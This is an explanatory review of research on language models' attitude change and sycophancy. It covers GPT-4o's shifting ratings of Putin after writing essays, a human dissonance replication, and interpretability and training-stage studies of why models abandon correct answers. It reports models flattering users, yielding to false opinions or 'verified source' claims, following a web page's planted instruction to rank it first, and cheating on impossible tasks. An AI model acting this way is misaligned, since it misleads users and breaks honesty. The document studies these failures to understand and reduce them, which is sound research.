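Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages of two groups, and $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. With a $d$ of 0.25, a random score from the higher group is above a random score from the lower group about 57% of the time. The gap between positive and negative essays had a $d$ of 3.2 without a choice and 4.2 with one. At 4.2, the score from the higher group is above the other more than 99% of the time.

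The effect of choice itself was smaller, increasing the shift in ratings by about a third in both directions. Compared with the control essays, ordered positive essays raised ratings by 0.95 and chosen ones by 1.24, while ordered negative essays lowered them by 0.81 and chosen ones by 1.09. Directly comparing ratings after chosen and ordered essays gives a $d$ of 0.98 for positive essays and only 0.25 for negative ones, but this imbalance is misleading because offering a choice also made GPT-4o slightly more favourable to Putin in general, even after the control essay.

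Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people, but $d$ exaggerates the difference. In a human experiment, the spread $s$ includes differences between people. All 900 conversations were with one model, so the ratings varied less and the same change in opinion produced a larger $d$. The raw scores are easier to interpret. According to the Harvard article, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. The article also reports that the researchers confirmed the result with essays about China's president, Xi Jinping, and Egypt's, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

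### Could the earlier text explain the effect of choice?

Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be a context window effect, in which praise for Putin early in a conversation makes later praise more likely. They suspect this is why GPT-4o changed its ratings even when it had no choice, which they describe as unusual in people. But they argue that the effect should be the same whether the model chose the essay or was told to write it. They conclude that the extra shift when it had a choice reflects something like human consistency, and a functional analogue of a self.

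GPT-4o might simply have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. This is useful evidence, but the four ratings may miss whatever in the essays swayed GPT-4o. A cleaner test would be to insert the same essay after both prompts. This is possible with a model because its only record of having written an essay is the text of the conversation.

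The prompts themselves are another possible cause, because they differed in tone and content as well as in choice. One was a polite request that explained which essay would help and why, and the other was a demand. Models respond to many details of a prompt, not only to the mood of the essay. Cummins and colleagues similarly argue that small, arbitrary changes in wording or formatting can have large effects. They don't consider the context window a rival hypothesis, because every effect in a language model depends on the text in that window.

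They are right that an effect of choice doesn't establish a self. But tracing the effect to the context window, like tracing a person's change of mind to something they heard, doesn't explain why the change of wording had this effect. The choice prompt strengthened the influence of positive and negative essays by similar amounts. If politeness had merely made GPT-4o more generous, it would have raised Putin's ratings after both. An arbitrary quirk of wording would have to push the ratings in opposite directions depending on the essay.

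### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins and colleagues repeated the first Putin study three times. In two versions, one run through the ordinary chat interface and the other through the API, GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations and the user supplied it in others. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single message, with labels attributing the essay to the model or the user. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every condition.

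This is strong evidence that an essay can influence GPT-4o even when GPT-4o didn't write it. It is weaker evidence that writing has no separate effect, because people can also think better of Putin after reading someone else's praise of him. An effect that appears in every condition may still be larger in some than in others. More importantly, Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not test the second study's main finding.

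They also argue that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since both become part of the context window. But the context window can contain labels that identify who wrote each part, and models can respond to them. In the conformity experiment by Soffer and colleagues, for example, the same wrong answers had about four times as much influence when they came from the model's own group.

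In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) presented new data that they said invalidated the objection's central claim about the evidence. They also denied treating the model as a person, pointing out that they had called its behaviour mimicry and had not claimed it was sentient.

Even when it doesn't imply sentience, "selfhood" may suggest something more stable than a model has. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured job candidates and technologies associated with whichever identity the prompt gave them, even when that identity was false. If GPT-4o has a self in the functional sense, a few words may be enough to replace it. That would be more consistent with a model playing a character than with one that has lasting attitudes of its own.

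### Do people show the effect of choice?

Lehr and colleagues describe choice as highly characteristic of this kind of attitude change in people. The largest human test did not find an effect of choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, one group was directly instructed to argue for higher tuition fees. A second group was given the same assignment but reminded that taking part was voluntary, and a third wrote about other policies that a university committee might consider.

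Students who received the reminder felt freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 for students who had simply been told to write. But the two groups' support for higher fees was almost the same, at 2.60 and 2.66 out of 9 ($d$ = −0.03, 95% CI from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who had written about other policies gave lower support, 2.14, so writing in favour of higher fees did have a small effect ($d$ = 0.26).

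Most of the students had also stated their attitudes at least a week earlier. Among these students, support rose by 1.00 point with a choice, 0.97 without one and 0.47 after the neutral essay. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and excluding students who disobeyed the essay instructions did not change the conclusions.

Earlier reviews had put the average effect of induced compliance at a $d$ of 0.81 or 0.51. But many of the underlying studies were small, and small studies often report exaggerated effects. Vaidis and colleagues based their experiment on one from 1983 that had only ten people per group and a $d$ of 2.40.

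It is not clear why the essays changed the students' attitudes. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote neutral essays, which fits dissonance theory better than self-perception theory. But their discomfort was the same whether or not they were given a choice, and students who felt more of it supported higher fees less afterwards. This pattern may only mean that the strongest opponents of higher fees disliked the task most. Vaidis and colleagues also suggest that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. That would be the closest human counterpart to what Cummins and colleagues describe in GPT-4o, because in both cases arguments for one side have just become prominent.

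One could object that the students given no choice still felt fairly free, whereas GPT-4o received an outright demand. A harsher order might produce an effect of choice in people.

### Was GPT-4o following the textbook?

If people do not reliably show the effect of choice, but GPT-4o does, the model may have learned the effect from descriptions of people rather than sharing the process behind their behaviour. Most psychology textbooks cover cognitive dissonance, usually with choice as a key ingredient. Lehr and colleagues also used an instruction typical of human dissonance experiments, telling GPT-4o that they already had more essays of one kind and so needed the other. The prompt did not name the theory, but the model could have recognised the procedure. In PsyAgentBench, one model produced some famous results only when the classic experiment was named.

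Two details fit this explanation less well. A model that followed the textbook would shift little when ordered to write an essay, but GPT-4o's shift under orders was about three-quarters as large as its shift when given a choice. Dissonance should also arise only when an essay conflicts with the writer's opinion. Unless GPT-4o was neutral about Putin, one of the two essays agreed with its starting view, yet having a choice increased the effect of both.

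The difference between GPT-4o and people may also be smaller than it looks from the values of $d$. In the raw scores, an essay written by choice moved GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's leadership and impact by roughly 12% to 17% of the scale, compared with 6% or 7% for the students. GPT-4o's shift was thus two or three times as large, whereas the corresponding values of $d$ differ about tenfold. Only about a quarter of GPT-4o's shift depended on choice. If the same were true of the students, choice would have changed their final support by about 0.11 points, a $d$ of roughly 0.06. The comparison of final attitudes narrowly rules out an effect of this size, but the comparison of changes in attitude, which included fewer students, does not.

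GPT-4o could also have learned the effect of choice from ordinary writing, where people often judge one another by what they choose to do. Suppose 80% of Putin's admirers would agree to a polite request for a positive essay, but only 40% of his critics would. Agreeing then doubles the odds that someone is an admirer. If everyone has to write the essay, writing it reveals nothing about the writer's opinion of him. A model that plays a character could infer its character's opinion in the same way, and so rate Putin as if it had chosen to praise him. Asking for its "true perceptions" would not prevent this, since the character would have true perceptions too.

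This explanation accounts for the effect of choice in both directions, and the essay's text accounts for the rest of the shift. It is also close to Bem's theory of how people learn their own attitudes. If Bem is right about people, GPT-4o might share a human mechanism at that level of description, though not the discomfort that Festinger had in mind. The January 2025 preprint used the broader term "cognitive consistency" in its title, and the Lehr and colleagues paper in the *Proceedings* replaced it with "cognitive dissonance". The broader term was safer because the experiment cannot distinguish Festinger's theory from Bem's.

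Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, show how hard it is to tell shared mechanism from surface mimicry by looking at behaviour. They had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments. In one, participants rated household products, chose one of two to keep and rated the products again. In the original study, people's rating of the chosen item rose by 0.86 points after a hard choice and 0.47 after an easy one. Gemma 2 on its own produced increases of only 0.20 and 0.02.

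The researchers then made the model answer a fixed series of questions before it acted. In one version, based on Festinger's theory, the questions were about conflicts between attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. Another was based on Elliot Aronson's idea that such conflicts matter only when they threaten people's view of themselves as good or competent. In a third, based on Bem's theory, the questions were about what kind of person the character was and what such a person would do. After a hard choice, the rating of the chosen item rose by 1.18, 1.55 and 1.45 points respectively, and by much less or not at all after an easy one.

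Matyas and colleagues had adjusted all three versions until they reproduced the known results, so their success is not evidence that any of the theories is true. But it does show that three different processes, written out in advance, can produce the same pattern of attitude change. Unaided, Gemma 2 did not reproduce the pattern, even though it had presumably encountered accounts of dissonance in its training text. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o wasn't imitating such accounts either, because it is a different model and had a different task.

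### Experiments that would decide the case

Some later research uses "dissonance" for a different kind of conflict. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), for instance, tests how GPT-4o and other models respond to dubious claims about topics like 5G and artificial sweeteners when the source and supporting evidence vary. Explaining the Putin result would require experiments that vary choice and authorship separately while keeping the essay the same.

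An experimenter could first ask for the model's opinion, then insert an essay and say who wrote it and whether the writer had a choice. The table shows when each explanation predicts that having a choice will increase the essay's influence on the model's opinion.

| Explanation | The prompt attributes the essay to someone else | The essay agrees with the model's earlier opinion | An unfamiliar story replaces the standard instructions |
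|---|---|---|---|
| The model continues the essay's tone | No effect of choice | No effect of choice | No effect of choice |
| It follows the textbook | No effect of choice | No effect of choice | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| It infers opinions from choices | Choice affects its guess about the writer's opinion, not its own | The effect remains | The effect remains |
| It resolves a conflict, as in dissonance theory | No effect of choice | No effect of choice | The effect remains |

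The prompts would also have to separate choice from politeness, for example by including a courteous order and a blunt offer of a choice. Another useful test comes from research on self-affirmation, in which people who first write about a value that matters to them usually change their attitudes less. In the simulations by Matyas and colleagues, the version based on Aronson's theory showed this reduction whatever the value was. The versions based on Festinger and Bem showed it only when the value was relevant to the task, as helpfulness is to agreeing to do the experimenter a favour.

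People would need to do the same experiment, with the same essays and instructions. Until they do, the study by Vaidis and colleagues is the best available guide to how people behave. A model whose opinions moved toward the views in its essays, whether or not it had a choice, would match the students in that study better than GPT-4o did.

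## What happens inside a model when it gives way?

OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights private, so the psychologists who argued about its essays on Putin could study only its answers. With an open model such as Meta's Llama, researchers can record the numbers the network computes, change some of them and run it again. Three studies from 2026 used such causal interventions to find out why models abandon correct answers. In each, changing a small part of a model's activity often stopped it from giving way.

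### From prompt to answer

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates an update and adds it to the token's vector:

$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, a running total called the residual stream. The terms $a_h^{(\ell)}$ come from the layer's attention heads, and $m^{(\ell)}$ comes from a component that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector of the prompt's final token to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

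Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Each head divides its attention among the current token and earlier ones, in shares that add up to 100%, and brings in information from each in proportion to its share. If a head at the end of a multiple-choice prompt gives 90% of its attention to option D, it brings in mostly information about option D. "Attention" is only a name for these shares and does not imply awareness. Llama 3 8B, a small model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

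### A small example of patching

An attention head might be active when a model gives way without helping to cause it. Activation patching tests whether the head contributes, by copying its activity from one run of the model into another.

Suppose a model correctly answers a chemistry question with (D), helium, but switches to (B), hydrogen, if the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". An experimenter runs the prompt without the user's opinion and records the output of one attention head, then runs the prompt with the opinion, replacing that head's output with the recorded one. The opinion is still in the prompt, and every other head can still use it.

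Say that D's logit is 4 higher than B's without the opinion, which makes D about 55 times as likely as B. With the opinion, D's logit is 2 lower, so B is about seven times as likely as D. After the patch, D's logit is 1 higher, and the model goes back to helium. The patch has undone half of the opinion's effect:

$$\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5$$

If the opinion did not affect a head, the head's output would be the same in both runs, so patching it would change nothing and the score would be 0. The heads' scores need not add up to 1, because one head can pass on information from another.

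### Heads that copy an answer

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used patching to trace persuasion through small models from four families. They asked the models 489 factual questions with four options each. Before listing the options, the user argued for a particular wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In the neutral version, the user expressed no preference. An instruction at the start told the models to put accuracy before agreement with the user.

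The researchers then selected clear cases in which an appeal had worked and patched each head from the neutral run into the persuaded one. A component's restoration score is the average increase in the probability of the right answer:

$$R(c) = \text{average of}\;\big[\,p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuaded run with } c \text{ patched}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuaded run})\,\big]$$

Most heads scored close to zero, but one or two in each model had a large effect. The table's second column shows how often an appeal led to a wrong answer on questions the model could otherwise answer.

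| Model | Wrong after an appeal | Strongest heads | Restoration score | Next strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | Layer 17, head 24 | 47 points | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | Layer 29, head 11 | 66 points | 12 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63% | Layer 18, head 19 | 36 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | Layer 24, heads 29 and 31 | 80 points together | 22 points |

Sun and colleagues call the strongest ones decision heads. To see what Llama's decision head contributes, they plotted its outputs in the three dimensions along which they varied most. The outputs formed four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a triangular pyramid. The output stayed near the right answer's corner when an appeal failed, and jumped to the corner of the answer the user had argued for when it succeeded. Some of this sharpness may come from the selection of cases, which left out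 near-ties between options. But the three dimensions do have a causal effect, since patching only those dimensions raised the probability of the right answer by 50 percentage points, while patching all the others had almost no effect.

A decision head could compute which answer is right, or it could copy an answer from the option that receives most of its attention. To test this, the researchers restored only the head's attention shares from the neutral run and left the options' content as it was in the persuaded run. This raised the probability of the right answer by 42 points, nearly as much as the 47 from patching the head's whole output. Persuasion in Llama therefore works mainly by moving the decision head's attention from one option to another.

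A single number for each option largely determines where that attention goes. Sun and colleagues approximate an option's attention score as

$$\text{score}_j \approx k\,(u \cdot r_j)$$

where $r_j$ is the vector at the end of option $j$, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $k$ is a positive number that is the same for all four options. The dot product $u \cdot r_j$ measures how far the vector extends in that direction, and the option with the highest value gets the most attention. When the researchers raised this value for a chosen option, the models selected that option more often, whichever it was. Changes in random directions had a negligible effect.

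Heads in earlier layers help to set this value by drawing on keywords in the user's argument. These are mainly names that identify the wrong answer, such as "Nigeria" in an argument that Nigeria is the answer, rather than words like "expert" or "proven". Sun and colleagues replaced the names with anonymous ones, then patched eight earlier heads from the original run into the anonymised run. This reproduced 72% of the difference between the two runs in Llama and 66% in OLMo, but only 32% in Qwen and 12% in Gemma. The early part of the route is therefore less completely identified than the later part, at least in Qwen and Gemma.

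Since the neutral prompt contained no argument, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from persuasion and how much from an extra mention of the wrong answer. Hu and Qu's experiments suggest that a mention can matter a great deal. In a further test, Sun and colleagues replaced the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The rate of wrong answers fell from 47% to 34% in Llama and from 54% to 27% in Qwen, so naming the answer made a substantial difference. But many appeals still worked, and the same decision heads still had the strongest effects.

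The decision heads are also used outside persuasion, and appear to be a general mechanism for choosing among options, one that arguments, evidence and instructions can all influence. Sun and colleagues tested them on questions that a short passage leaves open and a longer passage settles, so the model should change its answer when it sees the longer one. The same heads in Llama and Gemma again had the largest effect. Copying their output from the run with the longer passage into the run with the shorter one produced the right answer in 45% of cases for Llama and 47% for Gemma. In another task, models had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to rank it first, and the decision heads were again among those with the strongest effect.

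This makes it harder to protect a model from persuasion without making it ignore good evidence. The researchers trained a small correction to the decision heads' attention. It raised accuracy by 12 to 41 points after a misleading appeal and preserved at least 95% of the answers to neutral prompts. On the web-page task, the correction preserved only 68% to 82% of the models' choices when no page contained an instruction.

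### An opinion arrives before the answer

If decision heads only select an answer, something earlier must represent what the user wants. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who ran the ChangeMyView comparison.)

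They also needed to separate the effect of the user's opinion from ordinary answer selection, so they wrote another version of each question with no opinion and two labels swapped. Helium, for example, became option B instead of D, making B the correct answer. The model's answer changes from D to B in this version, as it does when the model gives way to the user's opinion.

The researchers replaced the final token's residual stream, one layer at a time, with its value from the run on the original question. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the swapped-label version had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. Patching the version with an opinion began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the final token several layers before the model started to retrieve an answer. The order was the same in the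 other two models.

In Llama, a fairly small group of early heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, carries this information. In cases selected so that Llama always adopted the user's wrong answer, patching just four opinion heads reduced that rate from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models, the information was spread across more heads. Switching off opinion heads also reduced agreement with wrong opinions, and accuracy on questions without an opinion fell only slightly.

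The researchers also tested trivia questions with no lettered options, conversations in which the user objected after the model had answered correctly, and opinions that described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of "hydrogen". In each case, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original test, so these heads can't simply be matching the letter B or the word "hydrogen".

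The opinion heads did not seem to carry the answer itself either. When the researchers copied an opinion head's output into a run with an unrelated trivia question, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied the output of a later head that retrieves answers. Chen and colleagues infer that an opinion head supplies something like a pointer to the option the user prefers, which has little effect in a prompt that doesn't contain that option.

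The mechanism was different when the user asked "Are you sure?" and said the answer didn't seem right, without proposing an alternative. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before, and heads' effects in the two situations were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for the other variations). Some of the heads specific to this kind of doubt carried information about the model's original right answer. Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer, so the model chooses another option. Gemma 2 gave way to this kind of doubt too rarely to test.

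The label "opinion head" may be too narrow. In another test, the prompt stated "The answer is (B)" without presenting it as anyone's opinion, and early heads still carried the wrong answer. This fits Hu and Qu's results with unattributed answers.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives a more general reason to be careful about such labels. In one example, switching off a group of heads in a Qwen model damaged its ability to add and subtract clock times, and restoring the main head's activity for the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Yet this head seemed to supply general information about the prompt rather than represent the operation the model should perform. When Quirke copied its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the model did not switch to adding. The addition answer became more likely, but the increase was slightly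 larger in a control that did not change the operation. Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence for their label because the same heads matter across several phrasings, but that evidence concerns which answer the user prefers, not how far the model should trust the user.

### Sources and users

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied trust more directly by varying who endorsed a wrong answer. They gave eight models trivia questions with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it, compared with 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five open models, vague suggestions had the least effect and notes citing a verified source had the most.

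A user who claimed to be a domain expert was usually less persuasive than the verified source. The share of wrong answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose by 79 percentage points with the source and 21 with the user. For Grok 4.20, the increases were 80 points and 1 point. Part of the gap could be due to wording, since the user was only "pretty sure" of the answer and a verified answer sounds more certain.

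To compare the two cues inside the open models, Kumar and Chopra calculated a direction for each. They averaged a model's activity over prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted its average activity on neutral prompts. They calculated the user direction in the same way. They could then remove a direction from the model's activity while it answered:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

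Here $h$ is the activity at some point in the network, $\hat{v}$ is the direction (scaled to length 1), and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. The product $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures how much of the activity lies along the direction. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0), setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves (0, 4), which removes the activity along that direction and keeps the rest unchanged.

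In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, each removal mainly affected agreement with the corresponding kind of cue. The table shows the change in the rate of agreement with a wrong answer, in percentage points. The assistant direction, included as a control, distinguishes the model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play.

| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a verified source | Wrong answer from a user |
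|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |

GPT-OSS showed a similar separation. Removing the source direction reduced agreement with sources by 78 points but slightly increased agreement with users. In OLMo 3.1, the separation was one-sided. Removing the user direction left agreement with sources unchanged, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction did (34 points). In these models, training that reduces agreement with users might not reduce agreement with sources.

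The source and user directions are still very similar, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical). At a cosine of 0.95, removing one direction leaves only 31% of the other's length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part represents who did. To support this, they added a direction derived from source prompts to conversations in which a user kept insisting on something false. GPT-OSS then gave way in 91% of these conversations instead of 39%, and Qwen3.5 in 63% instead of 45%. The other three models showed no clear change.

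The GPT-OSS results are hard to reconcile with this interpretation. If the shared part makes the model yield to users, removing it along with the source direction should have reduced agreement with users, but it did not. One possible explanation is that adding activity can change a model's behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use, a problem that Quirke notes in earlier work.

A more selective intervention gave clearer results. Kumar and Chopra quoted the same claim in every prompt but attributed it to either a verified expert source or the user. They then shifted the model's activity on the source prompts towards its typical activity on the user prompts, without changing the text. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1, this removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers' effects. Shifting the activity the other way made the user more persuasive. But only the source was described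 as a verified expert, so the intervention may have changed the speaker's apparent credentials as much as their identity.

These methods don't work on every model. Google's Gemma 4 abandoned 63% of its right answers when a verified source contradicted them. Kumar and Chopra found a direction in Gemma 4 that tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but adding or removing it did not reliably change the model's answers. For the other models, they often reported the effect at the layer and strength where it was largest, so some of those figures are probably too high.

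### Comparing the routes with people

None of the three studies tested people or set out to test whether models process persuasion as people do. Finding a cause inside a model is not in itself evidence of a shared mechanism, because surface imitation has internal causes too. A model that had merely learned to agree with experts would also have attention heads that produced the agreement. Whether the mechanism is shared depends on what the activity represents and how the model uses it.

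The results count against the crudest forms of imitation. The prompts were ordinary quiz questions, so the models were probably not recalling a famous experiment. The description of hydrogen changed Llama's answer through mostly the same attention heads as the letter B, so the model was not relying only on a link between particular words and a particular reply, but had to identify which option the user meant. It could still have identified that option and then agreed with the user out of habit.

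We can infer little either way from the generality of the decision heads. Asch's subjects used the same muscles to name the right line and the wrong one, but this does not show that their conformity was mere imitation. Evidence about whether a model weighs a source's reliability has to come from an earlier stage, where an endorsement leads the model to favour one option over another. Sun and colleagues found heads at that stage that draw on the name of the wrong answer, but they did not establish how an argument's credibility affects these heads.

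Kumar and Chopra come closest to testing this, because their direction specifically affects agreement with sources. Removing it also reduced agreement by roughly 20 to 30 points when the endorsement appeared in a retrieved document instead of the question. But the direction could represent either reliability or the presence of words like "verified". An experimenter could test which by describing one source as right on nine of its last ten answers, with no credentials, and another as verified but usually wrong. If the direction represents reliability, removing it should reduce agreement with the first source much more than with the second.

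The experiments don't justify matching the separate routes in models to the two kinds of social influence in people, with deference to sources as informational and agreement with users as normative. Kumar and Chopra's user claimed expertise, which is a reason to take the user's answer as information. Even "Are you sure?" is informative if users tend to ask it when something is wrong. A better test would vary the conditions that separate the two kinds of influence in people. If the match holds, removing the source direction should matter most when the model is least confident, and the effect of the user direction should depend on how the user has treated the model.

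Interventions on human brains leave a similar gap in the evidence. The magnetic-pulse experiment by Klucharev and colleagues and the experiments on language models each locate something that contributes to conformity, but they don't show that the two things have the same function, which a shared mechanism would require.

The models were also fairly small, with between 4 and 32 billion weights, and the questions had one right answer. The drug requests in the Wharton experiments instead tested whether a model would help. Researchers could look for the same heads in that task, but they would first need an open model that refuses such requests but gives in to persuasion.

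### Emotion and role

People may give way under pressure because they feel anxious or want to be liked, so a model might also give way because of internal states that play a similar role.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated way to find a direction in a model's activity for a character trait, given only a definition of the trait. When researchers pushed a model's activity along the direction for sycophancy, the model began to flatter the user. This is causal evidence that a model internally represents an ingratiating character and that this representation can affect its behaviour. But flattering a user is different from accepting a false claim, since a model could praise a user's question and still correct an error in it.

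Work on emotion has not yet established a similar link to persuasion. *Under Pressure* (2026) studies how small models respond to emotional wording and to several kinds of evaluative pressure, including on tasks with impossible constraints that tempt a model to cheat. It reports that emotional wording changes the models' behaviour and that these changes have structured internal correlates. Those correlates may not cause the changes, and cheating on an impossible task differs from yielding to someone's opinion.

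Kumar and Chopra tested whether emotional tone explains deference to sources. A note about a verified source sounds confident and positive, so their authority direction might have represented this tone instead of authority. They derived two more directions from words that people had rated for pleasantness and for excitement, and found that the authority direction hardly overlapped with either. Removing both emotional directions did not reduce agreement with a wrong source. Tone is therefore unlikely to explain the note's effect, but the note was not very emotional, and a threat or a plea might work differently. Some of Sun and colleagues' appeals were emotional, but their restoration scores are averages over all the appeals, so they don't isolate the effect of emotion.

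Removing the assistant direction helps test the idea that models defer because they are playing a helpful character. It made almost no difference to agreement with sources in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1, so deference in those models does not seem to depend on whatever distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The models could still be playing a character, since a fictional doctor or teacher would probably also trust a verified source. The results for OLMo 2 were less consistent. Removing the assistant direction at one layer reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did, but removing it at a different layer in another test had almost no effect.

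## Where in training does the susceptibility come from?

In the 1950s, the ethologist William Thorpe raised young chaffinches where they could not hear adult birds. As adults they still sang, and their songs were about the usual length but lacked the normal phrases and final flourish. A chaffinch can evidently sing without having heard other birds, but it needs to hear them to produce the detail of its song, which recordings of wild adults could not have shown.

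Researchers can similarly change a language model's training and check whether it still gives way to persuasion. Each account of a model's deference to experts requires something different from training, though the origin of a behaviour doesn't settle how it works now. The table shows what would happen to the authority effect under each account.

| Account | Remove psychologists' studies of persuasion | Remove episodes in which people give way | Change the post-training |
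|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | The effect remains | It remains if the model still has reason to learn which sources are reliable | It grows if training rewards the use of reliable sources |
| Recalled experiments | It disappears | It remains | It changes little |
| Learned cue-response links | It remains | It shrinks or disappears | It shrinks if new examples pair credentials with refusal |
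| Playing a character | It remains | It shrinks if the model no longer knows how such a character would respond | It changes with the character |

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive stages of training. These let researchers test the same model before and after it becomes an assistant.

### Human feedback as the suspected cause

The best-known explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found, in data where people had compared replies, that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Sometimes people preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The researchers concluded that these preferences probably contribute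 to sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later narrowed this explanation by re-examining three sets of human comparisons. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement in those cases, such as when a claim is correct, does not teach a model to flatter.

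In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training. After pretraining, each model learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from judgements of which replies were better (preference training). Two of the models also had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The table averages the results across the three models.

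| Test | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

On the last two tests, most of the increase came before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose from 82% to 94% during training on checkable answers, which did not reward pleasing anyone. That was a larger rise than during preference training.

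Human approval could still have had an indirect influence, since some example answers may come from assistants that had already gone through preference training. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can also strengthen the tendency without being its source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still treats it as having this strengthening effect, and proposes a training method that prevents the increase.

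### What base models already do

Base models' high rate of dropping right answers may partly reflect instability, because they often change their answers without any pressure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated a suggestion's influence from how firmly a model held its answer. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each running from a base model to a released assistant.

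Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a particular wrong answer 10%. The right answer leads by 8 to 1, and Yao and colleagues measure this lead by its natural logarithm, about 2.1. The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces the lead:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}\bigg|_{\text{before}} - \;\log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}\bigg|_{\text{after}}$$

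If someone endorses the wrong answer and the lead falls to 3 to 1, the push is about 1, not enough to change the answer. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so an assistant may change its answer less often than its base model even when a suggestion pushes it just as hard.

Every base model already responded more to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four sets of questions in each lineage, 200 in total. In 196 of them, the released model ranked the two suggestions in the same order as its base model. Some sensitivity to the source therefore develops from predicting text, without human raters or a trained assistant character.

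However, much of the professor's influence came from simply mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the professor's endorsement increased the odds of the wrong answer about 2.7 times as much as this mention did. Post-training raised that figure to between 7 and 55 in three lineages, but left it about the same in the Llama models. The stranger's endorsement never made an answer less likely, although an endorsement from someone who is almost always wrong is a good reason to choose another answer. The models seem to favour an answer because it was mentioned, with some added weight for the speaker's status, more than because they calculate the speaker's reliability. People might not draw the right conclusion about the stranger either.

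When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their answers, whereas the released models typically abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. When the user instead proposed a particular wrong answer, several released models adopted it almost as readily when they had been nearly certain as when they had been unsure. Informational influence in people should weaken as confidence grows, so this pattern is poor evidence that the models use information as humans do.

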